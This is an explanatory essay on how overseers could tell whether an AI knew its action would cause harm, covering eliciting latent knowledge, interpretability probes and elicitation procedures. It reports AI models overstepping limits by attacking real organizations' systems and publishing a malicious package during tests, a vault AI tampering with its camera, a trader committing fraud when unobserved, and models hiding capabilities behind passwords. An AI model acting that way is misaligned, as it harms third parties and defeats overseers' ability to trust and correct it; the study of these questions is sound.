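# Behavioral and internal criteria for saying that an AI knew its action would cause harm

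## What is at stake in asking whether an AI knew

When an AI system causes harm, the people responsible for it often want to find out whether the system knew that it would. The answer matters for assigning blame, but AI safety researchers also care about it because it determines the remedy. If the system lacked a relevant fact, it needs more information or more skill, but if it had the fact and acted anyway, more skill will not fix the problem. The question also comes up before the system acts, because an *overseer*, the person or group who must decide (possibly with AI help) whether an action is acceptable, wants to know what the system knows before approving it.

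*Knowledge of harm* is having the information that an action leads to an outcome of a kind people count as harm. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether an AI has that information. A modern AI system is a large neural network, made up of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs score well, and nobody can look up its beliefs in a file. People can study the network's internal workings or question it, but the two methods do not always give the same result.

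### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has far more sensors and actuators than its owner can operate, so an AI runs them while the owner watches the room through a camera.

The AI's core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate some of the forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast that model rates highest.

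Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but the owner can still see in the forecast a diamond on its pedestal. A sequence that stops a thief produces that picture, but so does one that lets the thief leave and feeds the camera a false image. Because the planner selects on the picture alone, it can choose the second sequence without any part of the system wanting to deceive. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors, and the owner would end up buying equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

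The predictor, though, seems to know about the tampering. It correctly forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after the diamond had left the room, and it could hardly have done so unless its computation took the tampering into account. To question the predictor, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

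A reporter has to learn from examples. People can supply correct answers for easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, but not for hard cases, in which the footage fools them. The plan is to train the reporter on the easy cases and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

At least two quite different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, the authors suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark which variable depends on which. The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the actions, works out probabilities for all the others, and uses these to predict the later footage. The owner reasons with a different network. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with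 values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

A *direct translator* uses the predictor's whole picture of the situation. It converts the predictor's network into the owner's by finding the diamond among the points in space and setting the owner's variable to match. A *human simulator* uses only the forecast video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer. Training penalizes any gap between the reporter's answer and a label, which is a person's judgment based only on the same video and actions. Wherever that judgment is correct, both reporters match it and receive no penalty.

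| Situation | Camera shows | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, no theft | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Easy case, obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | "No" | "No" |
| Hard case, hidden tampering | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in the hard case, which cannot serve as training data because the person labeling it would wrongly write "yes". If a few such cases are included by accident, they make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces the wrong label while training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

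Training would not necessarily produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translating the predictor's own understanding is the most natural way to answer questions, and they leave open which reporter would emerge. Their worry is clearest in a version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A direct translator there must store the exact pattern of cells behind every object that people talk about, so it grows with the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect those objects to behave, and these grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator could be the simpler program, and a training method that favors simple programs might then find it first. The argument concerns an idealized predictor, and they call the vault a simplified caricature. They want a method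 that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe one coherent way it would fail. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training fails in this way.

### Misalignment, mistakes and informed oversight

The safety plan of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also distinguishes risks partly by what the AI knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts the risks of advanced AI into four areas. Two of them, misuse, where a user sets out to do harm, and structural risks, where no single party is at fault, do not depend on what the AI knew. The other two do, because in *misalignment* the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while in a *mistake* it does not know that its outputs will lead to the harm. The paper's example of a mistake is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a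 transmission line by overloading it, unaware that the line needs maintenance.

If the maintenance record had been in the system's data, and the system had worked out that the line would fail, the same power cut would be a case of misalignment, and the recommended safeguards would be different. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend roughly what safety engineers already do: build more capable systems, verify actions before they take effect, deploy in stages, and keep AI away from settings where a few errors could be catastrophic. For misalignment, they propose oversight during training, monitoring afterwards, and security measures of the kind a company uses against an untrusted insider. They think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of the plan, so classifying a harm as a mistake puts it outside most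 of their proposed safeguards.

The oversight part rests on a principle called *informed oversight*: an overseer can rule out misalignment if they know everything the AI knew when it produced an output and judge the output correctly. Under the more exact definition, a misaligned output causes harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that the designers would not endorse. An overseer who knows all of those reasons and judges well will reject the output, so if such an overseer approves an output, no reason of that kind was behind it.

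Shah and colleagues point out that the principle does not protect against mistakes. They imagine an AI that designs a new chemical compound without foreseeing its destructive properties. An overseer who knew everything the AI knew would have approved the compound.

The overseer therefore has to match "everything the AI knew", and the size of that task depends on what counts as knowing. Shah and colleagues use a broad meaning, which includes rules of thumb that the system learned in training but could not put into words. They compare these to a person's unconscious biases. A narrower meaning would give the overseer less to match, but harm caused by such a rule would then count as a mistake, and informed oversight could no longer be relied on to catch it.

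### The plain fact and its badness

Knowledge of harm has two parts. In the vault example, the first is knowing that the diamond is gone, which a person in the room could check by looking. The second is knowing that the loss is bad, which depends on what the owner wants. If the owner had sold the diamond and sent for a courier to collect it, its absence would not be a harm.

Christiano and colleagues want the AI to report only the plain fact. In what they call "narrow" elicitation, people already understand the questions, and each question has a clear right answer for anyone who can see what is going on. "How good are the consequences of this action?" is not such a question. Answering it for the distant future might require concepts that nobody has yet. They give the example of deciding whether some alien form of life has moral value. People would have no settled answer of their own to compare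 with the AI's.

They also argue that plain facts may be enough for safety. An owner who learns that the video does not show the real room can reject the plan without knowing how the trick works. More broadly, they hope that AI systems can keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, and that people can then work out hard questions of value for themselves. On this view, borderline cases matter less than one might expect, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

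Narrow questions would miss some harms. In one example the authors give, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement so well that five years later the viewer decides to devote all available time to making paperclips. Nothing looks amiss at any point, so narrow questions would not expose the advertisement. The authors would handle such cases separately, by comparing many futures that look equally good in advance and distrusting a conclusion that appears in only one of them. They say they are a long way from making that idea precise.

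DeepMind's definition raises the same issue, since "knowingly causes harm" might require the system to recognize the harm as unwelcome. Shah and colleagues do not require this. They describe a stock-trading AI whose training rewarded profit and punished insider trading only when someone noticed it. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, but they still class it as misaligned. For most purposes, overseers can therefore ask whether the system knew what its action would do, and decide for themselves whether that counts as harm.

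### Two criteria for knowing

It can be hard to show that a system knew even the plain fact, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found in 2026. Several of its models had broken into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Their prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, so it knew the plain fact and misjudged what it meant. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning kept returning to the view that everything around it was simulated.

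In July, Anthropic judged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, largely because it believed the models had mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation. In September, it changed its verdict to misalignment and regretted having drawn such firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements. By then, its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way at about 1% of its steps. Readings of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was internally less confident than some of its statements implied.

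This does not prove that Mythos 5 knew. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it mostly stopped when they told it unambiguously that a target was real. They attributed its behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. Under DeepMind's broad definition, a learned bias like this is part of the system, so the harm would probably count as misalignment even if the model never concluded that its targets were real. Under a stricter view of knowledge, the harm might count as a mistake.

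There are two rival criteria for settling such cases. According to the *internal criterion*, a system knows something if its internal computation represents it in the right way, whether or not the system could report it. According to the *behavioral criterion*, a system knows something if some allowed *elicitation procedure*, meaning a prompt, a reward for true answers, or further training, would get the system to report it. The behavioral criterion therefore covers much more than what a model writes down while it works, which was most of the evidence Anthropic had in July. In the vault example, a predictor that represents the diamond as missing meets the internal criterion even if its reporter is a human simulator, but it meets the behavioral criterion only if some other procedure would elicit the answer "no".

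Overseers have tools that correspond loosely to the two criteria. *Amplified oversight*, also called scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge alone, for instance by having two systems point out flaws in each other's answers. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computation to determine what the model represents and why it acts as it does. Informed oversight requires the overseer to learn everything the AI knew, but amplified oversight can reveal only what AI systems can be brought to report. The choice of criterion may therefore determine whether amplified oversight could be enough, even in principle, or whether someone must also examine the model's internals.

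## The internal criterion: knowledge as information the system holds and uses

Philosophers disagree about belief in a way much like the split between the internal and behavioral criteria. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that representationalists look for the inner states that make up a belief, while dispositionalists define belief by its connection to behavior. The internal criterion follows the representationalists, so it needs an account of what it means for a neural network to represent a fact. As a network processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. On the simplest account, the network represents a fact if someone can read the fact off those numbers.

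### Decodability

Let x be an input, h(x) the activations that the network computes from it, and Z some fact about the situation, such as whether an action will overload a power line. A *probe* is a small classifier g that predicts Z from h(x). Researchers train it on inputs for which they know Z and then measure its accuracy on new ones. Belinkov (2021) reviews this procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Z is *decodable* if there is a probe g such that g(h(x)) = Z for nearly all the inputs of interest.

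The internal criterion rules out some claims to knowledge. In DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral. If nothing in the input hints at the funeral, no probe can recover that fact from the activations.

When a fact does follow from the input, however, decodability is a very weak requirement. Suppose a prompt contains the number 8,633, which is the product of the primes 89 and 97. If the activations preserve the prompt, a strong enough probe can recover the number, factor it and output 89, even if the network has only copied the number. The same is true of any fact that a program can compute from the input, as long as different inputs always produce different activations. Some function then maps the activations h(x) back to the input x, and a probe can apply that function and run the program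 on the result.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) proves a version of this for BERT, an early language model from Google. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can increase the information the data carry about something else. I(Z; x) is the information that a sentence x carries about a grammatical fact Z, and I(Z; h(x)) is the information that the network's activations h(x) carry about it. The network computes its activations from the sentence, so I(Z; x) ≥ I(Z; h(x)). The activations also determine the sentence, so I(Z; h(x)) ≥ I(Z; x). The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about the grammatical fact as the sentence does.

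The proof assumes that no two sentences share the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved this for the standard design of today's language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). If the starting weights are random, then with probability one, different prompts lead to different activations after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two prompts with the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from its activations. Someone could deliberately build an exception, for instance by giving two words the same starting vector. Otherwise, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the only difficulty is computing the prompt efficiently.

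Counting all decodable information as knowledge would therefore remove most of the distinction between misalignment and mistakes. In Shah and colleagues' example of the chemical compound, the destructive properties that the AI failed to foresee follow from the compound's structure. The activations contain that structure, so a probe containing a chemistry simulator could output "destructive". The AI would then count as having known, as it would for nearly any harm that somebody could have worked out from the input. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares merely carrying information to animal tracks in snow. A person can learn from the tracks which animals passed, even though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

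### Limits on the probe

In these examples, the probe does computation that is wrongly attributed to the network. An obvious fix is to allow only simple probes, so that success shows the network has already done the hard part of the computation. Researchers often use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form of this idea, based on a chosen class of permitted probes. A probe's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. H(Z) is the lowest average error that any probe in the class can achieve when guessing Z without the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the lowest when the probe sees them. The usable information about Z is H(Z) − H(Z | h). If the class contains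 every possible function, this is the ordinary measure of information, and the triviality problem returns.

With a smaller class, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which unlimited computing power could turn into the plain text. In the ordinary sense, both carry the same information, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Similarly, a linear probe should learn almost nothing about a number's prime factors from activations that store only the number, but a great deal if the network has factored it and stored the result plainly. *Conditional probing* (2021) refines the measure by counting only the usable information that the activations add to a baseline.

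Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang in which the same probe is trained on random labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorizing them, so one that does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones is better evidence about the network. Linear probes tend to pass this check, while more complex ones tend to fail. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the most accurate probe is the best one for measuring how much information the activations hold. They accept that people may care instead about how easy the information is to extract, but they consider ease of extraction hard to define. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of ease, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

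Limiting the probe also makes the verdict depend on the investigator's tools, because what a probe can detect is at best a proxy for what the rest of the network uses. The network might store a fact in a form that its later layers can use but a linear probe cannot detect. If the network then used that fact in causing harm, the probe's failure would not show that the network didn't know it. The opposite error is also possible, since a probe can detect information that the network doesn't need for its task. In work that Belinkov cites, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a certain property did not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict that property from the activations.

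### The demand for use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses. The internal criterion therefore also requires that the system use the information it holds. According to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a property must be decodable from a model's activations for the model to use it, but a model can also encode a property without using it.

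To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers run it on x as far as h(x), change the activations so that the probe now outputs "not Z", disturbing the rest as little as possible, and let the network finish. If the output changes as it should if Z were false, the network was using that feature. The expected change is easy to specify for grammar. After the word "people", a language model gives a high probability to "are", and if researchers change the number feature from plural to singular, the model should switch to "is".

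Decoding and intervention can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found parts of the network where a probe read the count accurately but changing the activations no longer affected the answer. In other parts, changing the activations flipped the answer although the probe recovered little. A better probe might have found the count in those parts, or the activations might have carried some intermediate signal. Either way, an investigator who relied on the probe alone would have misjudged both groups.

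Under the stronger internal criterion, a system knows Z if some feature of its computation tracks Z and helps produce its output. A system can meet this criterion without acting out of a desire for Z. The SmartVault's AI as a whole holds and uses information that would have been grounds for rejecting the plan, but no part of it chose the plan because it wanted the harm.

### The Alignment Research Center's conditions

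Christiano and colleagues set a similar requirement in an appendix on what "knowledge" means. They consider a system that gave answer A to a question when A′ was the better answer, and list seven features that together would strongly suggest the system knew A′ was better. Several of these features involve *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces.

| Condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
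| The question is plainly about something in the world, Z | The question |
| A and A′ are very different answers | The question |
| Z has observable effects that people roughly understand | The world |
| The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge Z, if that lowered its loss | Behavior |
| Which output is best depends on Z | The task |
| A feature of the computation robustly correlates with Z, and this correlation causes lower loss | Internal computation |
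| On this very input, the output does much better with A′ true than it would with A true, because of that same feature | Output and internal computation |

The first three exclude questions without a clear right answer. Christiano and colleagues mention people who blame the flu on miasma, a supposed bad air, and ask an AI about it. The AI knows about viruses, but these people's idea of miasma is too vague for its answer to be plainly wrong.

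The fourth condition is behavioral. An examiner can test the AI's grasp of language by giving it tasks, and the rest of the condition concerns what the AI would say under the right incentives. The sixth is internal and requires both decodability and use. The system's internal state must correlate with Z, and that correlation must be why the system performs well. The seventh applies this requirement to a single occasion. For example, a model that runs a power grid might have a feature that tracks worn lines and usually helps it, but the feature might have been inactive on the day of an accident because the maintenance record was in an unusual format. An examiner can compare losses using only the model's outputs, but must look inside the model to find out whether that feature made the difference.

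In the vault, whether the seventh condition is met depends on which fact we ask about. When the diamond has been stolen but the camera falsely shows it in place, the predictor gains a lot by tracking the tampering, because its forecast would be badly wrong if the camera were working. It may gain nothing by tracking the diamond, since the false image looks the same whether or not the diamond is there. A predictor that training scores only on camera footage could then know that the image is false without knowing that the diamond is gone. Knowledge of the tampering is enough for an owner deciding on the plan, but someone asking afterwards whether the AI knew about the theft might have to say no. Christiano and colleagues leave the choice of counterfactual open, because they refer only to "some kind of counterfactual" in which A is the better answer.

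They do not present the list as a definition. They say that none of the conditions is necessary for knowledge and that they do not know how to test them in an arbitrary case. They can also imagine a system that meets all seven but intuitively did not know. Until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". The lack of a definition matters less for their purpose, because they are looking for clear failures of proposed training methods and can ignore any case in which it is debatable what the system knew. An investigator of a real accident cannot ignore debatable cases, and Anthropic's difficulty in deciding what Claude Mythos 5 believed about its targets suggests that they will be common.

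### DeepMind's intrinsic reasons

Shah and colleagues chose a much broader notion. They call the reasons behind a misaligned output *intrinsic reasons*, meaning factors that the AI system could in principle predict, even if they lie only in its training. A factor that the system cannot put into words still counts if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the activations. They distinguish faulty inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, from flawed cognition that has other causes, though they say the two may be hard to separate. A factor in the surroundings, like the funeral, is an extrinsic reason, and the harm it leads to is a mistake.

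Shah and colleagues set no limit on the probe, so the triviality problem may return. The word "reason" partly guards against this, since the factor has to lie behind the output, and a probe that computes something the model never used has not found a reason for that output. But this does not settle the case of the chemical compound, because the compound's structure lies behind the design and the danger follows from the structure. Shah and colleagues call this harm a mistake, which requires some limit on what an AI "could in principle predict", and they do not state one.

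The example of biased loan decisions shows how much an intrinsic reason for a harmful output can differ from knowledge of harm. The system rejects applicants from minority groups disproportionately often, and the suggested reason is a part of the model that changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. If a probe can read the status and editing that feature changes the decision, the feature passes the tests for decodability and use. But it represents only the applicant's status. The model may have no feature for whether the applicant would have repaid the loan or whether the refusal does any damage, so it has an intrinsic reason for a harmful output without clearly having the information that the output is harmful. An overseer would still want to find that reason, because anyone who saw how it affected the decision would reject the decision.

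Now suppose that the model does not track status, and has learned from biased past decisions to mark down applicants from certain neighborhoods. A probe might still recover status from the address, but the model does not use that information. It therefore does not know that it is treating minority applicants differently, by the stronger internal criterion. The harm is still misalignment under DeepMind's definition, because the biased records were a faulty input to training.

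The definition fits the trading AI least well. Shah and colleagues suggest that, besides the rewards for unnoticed fraud, its behavior may have another cause: a part of the model that tracks whether an action will be caught and influences what the AI does. Finding such a part would be good evidence that the system held information about its overseers' objections, even if it believed its trades were legitimate.

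But Shah and colleagues also suggest that the system might come to its belief by forgetting the fraudulent action. Selection could then produce a trader that has no record of the fraud and no part that tracks detection. The cause of the harm would lie in its reward history. Probing or questioning the model might not reveal that cause, so an overseer would need to study how developers had trained it. Shah and colleagues say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input, because they count the specification behind its training as a property of the model. For this trader, that is true only if "the model" includes its history. The broad definition makes sense for a safety plan, since it keeps such a system under the safeguards against misalignment. But it seems too broad as an account of what the system knew, since most people would probably say that the training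 was at fault and the trader did not know.

### Four conditions for a belief

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a stricter test in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on it. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, see and edit all of its activations. The test is whether the model internally tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to produce its output. It has four conditions, each a matter of degree.

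The first is *accuracy*, which means the tags should mostly be right on subjects where the model can be expected to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its good performance. Accuracy is not enough, since researchers can check it only on settled facts, where truth goes together with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to one set of common facts, the accuracy of an earlier team's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

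*Coherence* means that the tags are logically consistent with each other and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the model gives a high probability to "Paris is in France", it should give a low one to the denial. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, many things besides the model's beliefs are coherent in this way, so a probe might instead pick up what most Westerners believe.

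Herrmann and Levinstein use *uniformity* to mean that the same way of reading the tag works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. If uniformity holds, a probe trained on subjects where researchers know the answers would also work on subjects where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, because in some models the direction that marks truth seems to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

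The last condition is *use*. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers flip its internal tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the tag. Real cases are harder because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A deceptive model and a truthful one can both use the same true belief but produce different outputs.

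Not all four conditions seem necessary for knowledge of harm. Accuracy and use resemble the Alignment Research Center's internal conditions, but coherence and uniformity apply to a general way of marking sentences as true. A predictor could have a feature for camera tampering, and rely on it, without any such general marker. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to the people studying it. An overseer has good reason to want uniformity because it makes knowledge easier to measure, but a system without it could still have known that its action would cause harm.

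Friedl and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs without a tag, as a causal model of its surroundings. The agent's best guess about a variable is the most probable value given what it observes. They rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem that any agent performing optimally under every change to its environment must have learned a close approximation to the true causal model. One of their examples is an AI that reports the weather after its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable AI stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from its other measurements, which it could hardly do without some model of how the gauge and the wind are related.

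If this carried over to real systems, investigators could infer what a system represents from how well it copes with change. But the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision affects nothing in the environment except its own score, and harm is an effect on the environment. Other researchers have only partly extended the result to decisions with wider effects. Even a system with a good model of the world may not have used the relevant part of it when it acted.

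### Representations that are not beliefs

A system can also represent things that it does not believe. The philosopher Derek Shiller bases an objection on this in his post *Two challenges for ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge"). The vault's AI might predict what a thief or a guard will do by tracking what each believes. A careful AI might even work out what another superintelligent system with the same sensors would conclude. Because this imagined observer would usually agree with the AI, a reporter could learn to read out the observer's beliefs instead of the AI's own, pass every check in training, and give misleading answers later.

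Shiller's second example is an AI whose opinions emerge from many specialized sub-agents, as a senate's position does from its members. A reporter might rely on one sub-agent that is usually in the majority. This works until the majority changes, and it is not obvious how a reporter would learn to combine the sub-agents' views correctly.

The use condition partly solves this problem. A simulated thief's beliefs improve the AI's forecasts, so they pass a crude test for use. But they help because they track the thief, whereas Christiano and colleagues require the correlation with Z itself to lower the loss. If researchers edit the AI's picture of the thief's beliefs, the forecast of the thief's movements should change, while the forecast of the diamond's location should change only as far as those movements affect it. In principle, such an edit could separate the AI's own view even from that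 of an imagined observer who always agrees with it. However, researchers would need to understand the system well enough to predict what each edit should do. The senate case is harder because there may be no single feature to edit. If one sub-agent represents the harm and the others outvote it, the system holds the information and one part uses it, but it is unclear whether the system as a whole knew.

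Hofweber and colleagues offer another way to tell beliefs from other representations. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it contains a model of the world, because its internal states are supposed to help it predict text and are not defective merely for being false. Further training that rewards truthful answers could change this by making truth a standard for those states.

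This would not remove Shiller's problem. People can reward only the answers they judge to be true, so a model might learn human approval as its standard, as with the human simulator. The argument also matters less for harm than for belief. On this view, the vault's predictor may believe nothing because it learned only to forecast footage, but it would still have the information its owner needs.

Shiller's other challenge concerns beliefs that a system does not store explicitly. A reporter has to infer these from what the system does represent, as a careful reader infers how much time has passed between two chapters of a novel. But a lazy student who skipped some chapters also infers what happened in them, and Shiller sees no obvious way to tell the good kind of inference from the bad in a system that people do not understand. The probe that factors 8,633 is an extreme case of the bad kind,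 since it supplies a conclusion that the network never reached.

Some real cases will fall in between. A grid controller might represent that a line is worn and that its plan will overload the line, and use both facts for other purposes without combining them. By the stronger internal criterion, the controller would not know that the line will fail, because no feature of its computation tracks the failure. But a single question about the line might be enough to make it draw that conclusion.

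## The behavioral criterion: knowledge as what the system could be induced to report

Under the behavioral criterion, a grid controller may have known that the line would fail even if it put its two facts together only when asked a question. Whether it knew depends on which questions, rewards and kinds of training the criterion allows, so an exact version must specify them.

### An exact definition

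Let p be a claim, such as "this action will overload the line", and take a range of situations, including some where p is true and some where it is false. Let E be a set of elicitation procedures, and let B be a limit on the number of questions, the amount of training data and the computing time. A system knows p in a particular situation, relative to E and B, if a single procedure in E, kept within B, leads the system to report p in nearly every situation where p is true, including this one, and in almost none where p is false. The procedure must also not give the system the information that p is true.

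The condition about false cases excludes instructions like "Say that the line will fail", which would make almost any language model say so even when the line was sound. A single procedure must also work across all the cases. Otherwise an investigator who already knew which lines were worn could get a perfect record by using "Say yes" for those and "Say no" for the sound ones. Giving the system a maintenance record it had never seen would also supply p. Asking "Will this line fail?" would not supply p, because the question is the same whether or not the line will fail.

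The definition mentions the particular situation separately because a system can be reliable in general and wrong on the day of an accident. To find out what it knew that day, investigators can question a copy with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and the same inputs. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos 5. The copies' more accurate judgments count toward knowledge by the behavioral criterion.

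Adding procedures to E or raising B can only increase what a system counts as knowing. If E includes only reading what the system volunteers, the system counts as knowing very little. If E includes unlimited training, the system would count as having known almost anything that follows from its inputs, because an investigator could teach it to work that out. Unlimited probes cause the same triviality problem for the internal criterion.

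### What "could" leaves open

The set and the budget are needed because "could" has no fixed meaning. The philosopher David Lewis explained in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that to say something can happen is to say it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. An ape can't speak Finnish, because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak it as far as his larynx and nervous system were concerned, but he couldn't given that he had never learned the language. Both statements about Lewis are true, and an argument goes wrong only if it switches between them.

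"The model could have told us" is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that the model would have told us if we had asked a different question, or if further training had changed its weights. Garrett's *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* (2026) adds that compatibility alone does not give anyone an ability. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, and with irrelevant facts such as who is president. For the same reason, the definition requires a procedure that would actually produce a true report from the model, not just the possibility of one.

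The criterion must also specify whether the budget covers finding the procedure or only running it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained language models to hide certain capabilities until someone entered a password. Suppose a vault AI reports tampering honestly, but only after a password of ten random letters. Entering the password takes almost no effort, so if E includes every possible prompt and B covers only running them, the AI counts as knowing about the tampering. But an overseer without the password would have about 141 trillion combinations to try. Someone assigning blame would probably ignore the difficulty of that search, since the AI had the fact all along, but an overseer deciding whether to approve a plan has to take it into account.

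The criterion also depends on whether E contains only the procedures that exist today. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes elicited hidden capabilities long after a model's release, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that elicitation methods have to improve along with models to draw out everything a model can do. If E is limited to current methods, a model can go from not knowing to knowing when somebody invents a better prompt, even though the model itself hasn't changed. That is a strange way to describe the model, but it accurately describes what its overseers can find out.

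### A ladder of procedures

The procedures that might go into E form a rough ladder, from asking a question to reading the system's activations.

| Procedure | What newly counts as known | What the procedure works on |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | What the system states when asked | Outputs |
| Many prompts and samples | What it states under some wordings or on some tries | Outputs |
| Rewards for true answers | What it had no incentive to state | Weights, if the reward is part of training |
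| Cross-examination | What it concludes only when asked about related facts | Outputs |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples) | What it could not yet put into words | Weights |
| A reporter trained on activations | What its own outputs would never express | Activations |

A model's answer to a plain question can depend on the wording. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) describes a common test in which a language model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". A model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". The common test and the definition above both require only one successful wording, but under the definition that wording has to work across the range, which for a fixed fact like this means trying it on other countries.

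What a system reports can also depend on how much the question reveals. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) notes that people can often confirm something when asked a yes-or-no question but fail to recall it on their own, such as the last names of college acquaintances. An AI might likewise say yes to "Has someone tampered with the camera?" and no to "Is anything wrong?" An overseer who has never thought of tampering can ask only the second question.

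Asking many times and in many ways brings out facts that the system reaches only sometimes. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses "latent knowledge" for information present in a model that the model does not reliably produce when it always picks the most probable next word. In a study of codes for medical terms, latent knowledge was the best predictor of how quickly a model learned a code in fine-tuning, so the occasional right answers were probably more than luck. Luck is a serious problem with yes-or-no questions, though, because a system that guesses at random will give the right answer at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. An investigator who picks out that answer has supplied p rather than drawn it from the system, so investigators have to fix the rule for choosing among answers, such as taking the majority, in advance.

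Rewards are meant to bring out what a system could say but would not say without them. For a language model, the reward is usually a score in training. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affected the score and adjusts the weight accordingly. Using rewards to apply the behavioral criterion therefore draws on the system's internals, even though no person reads them.

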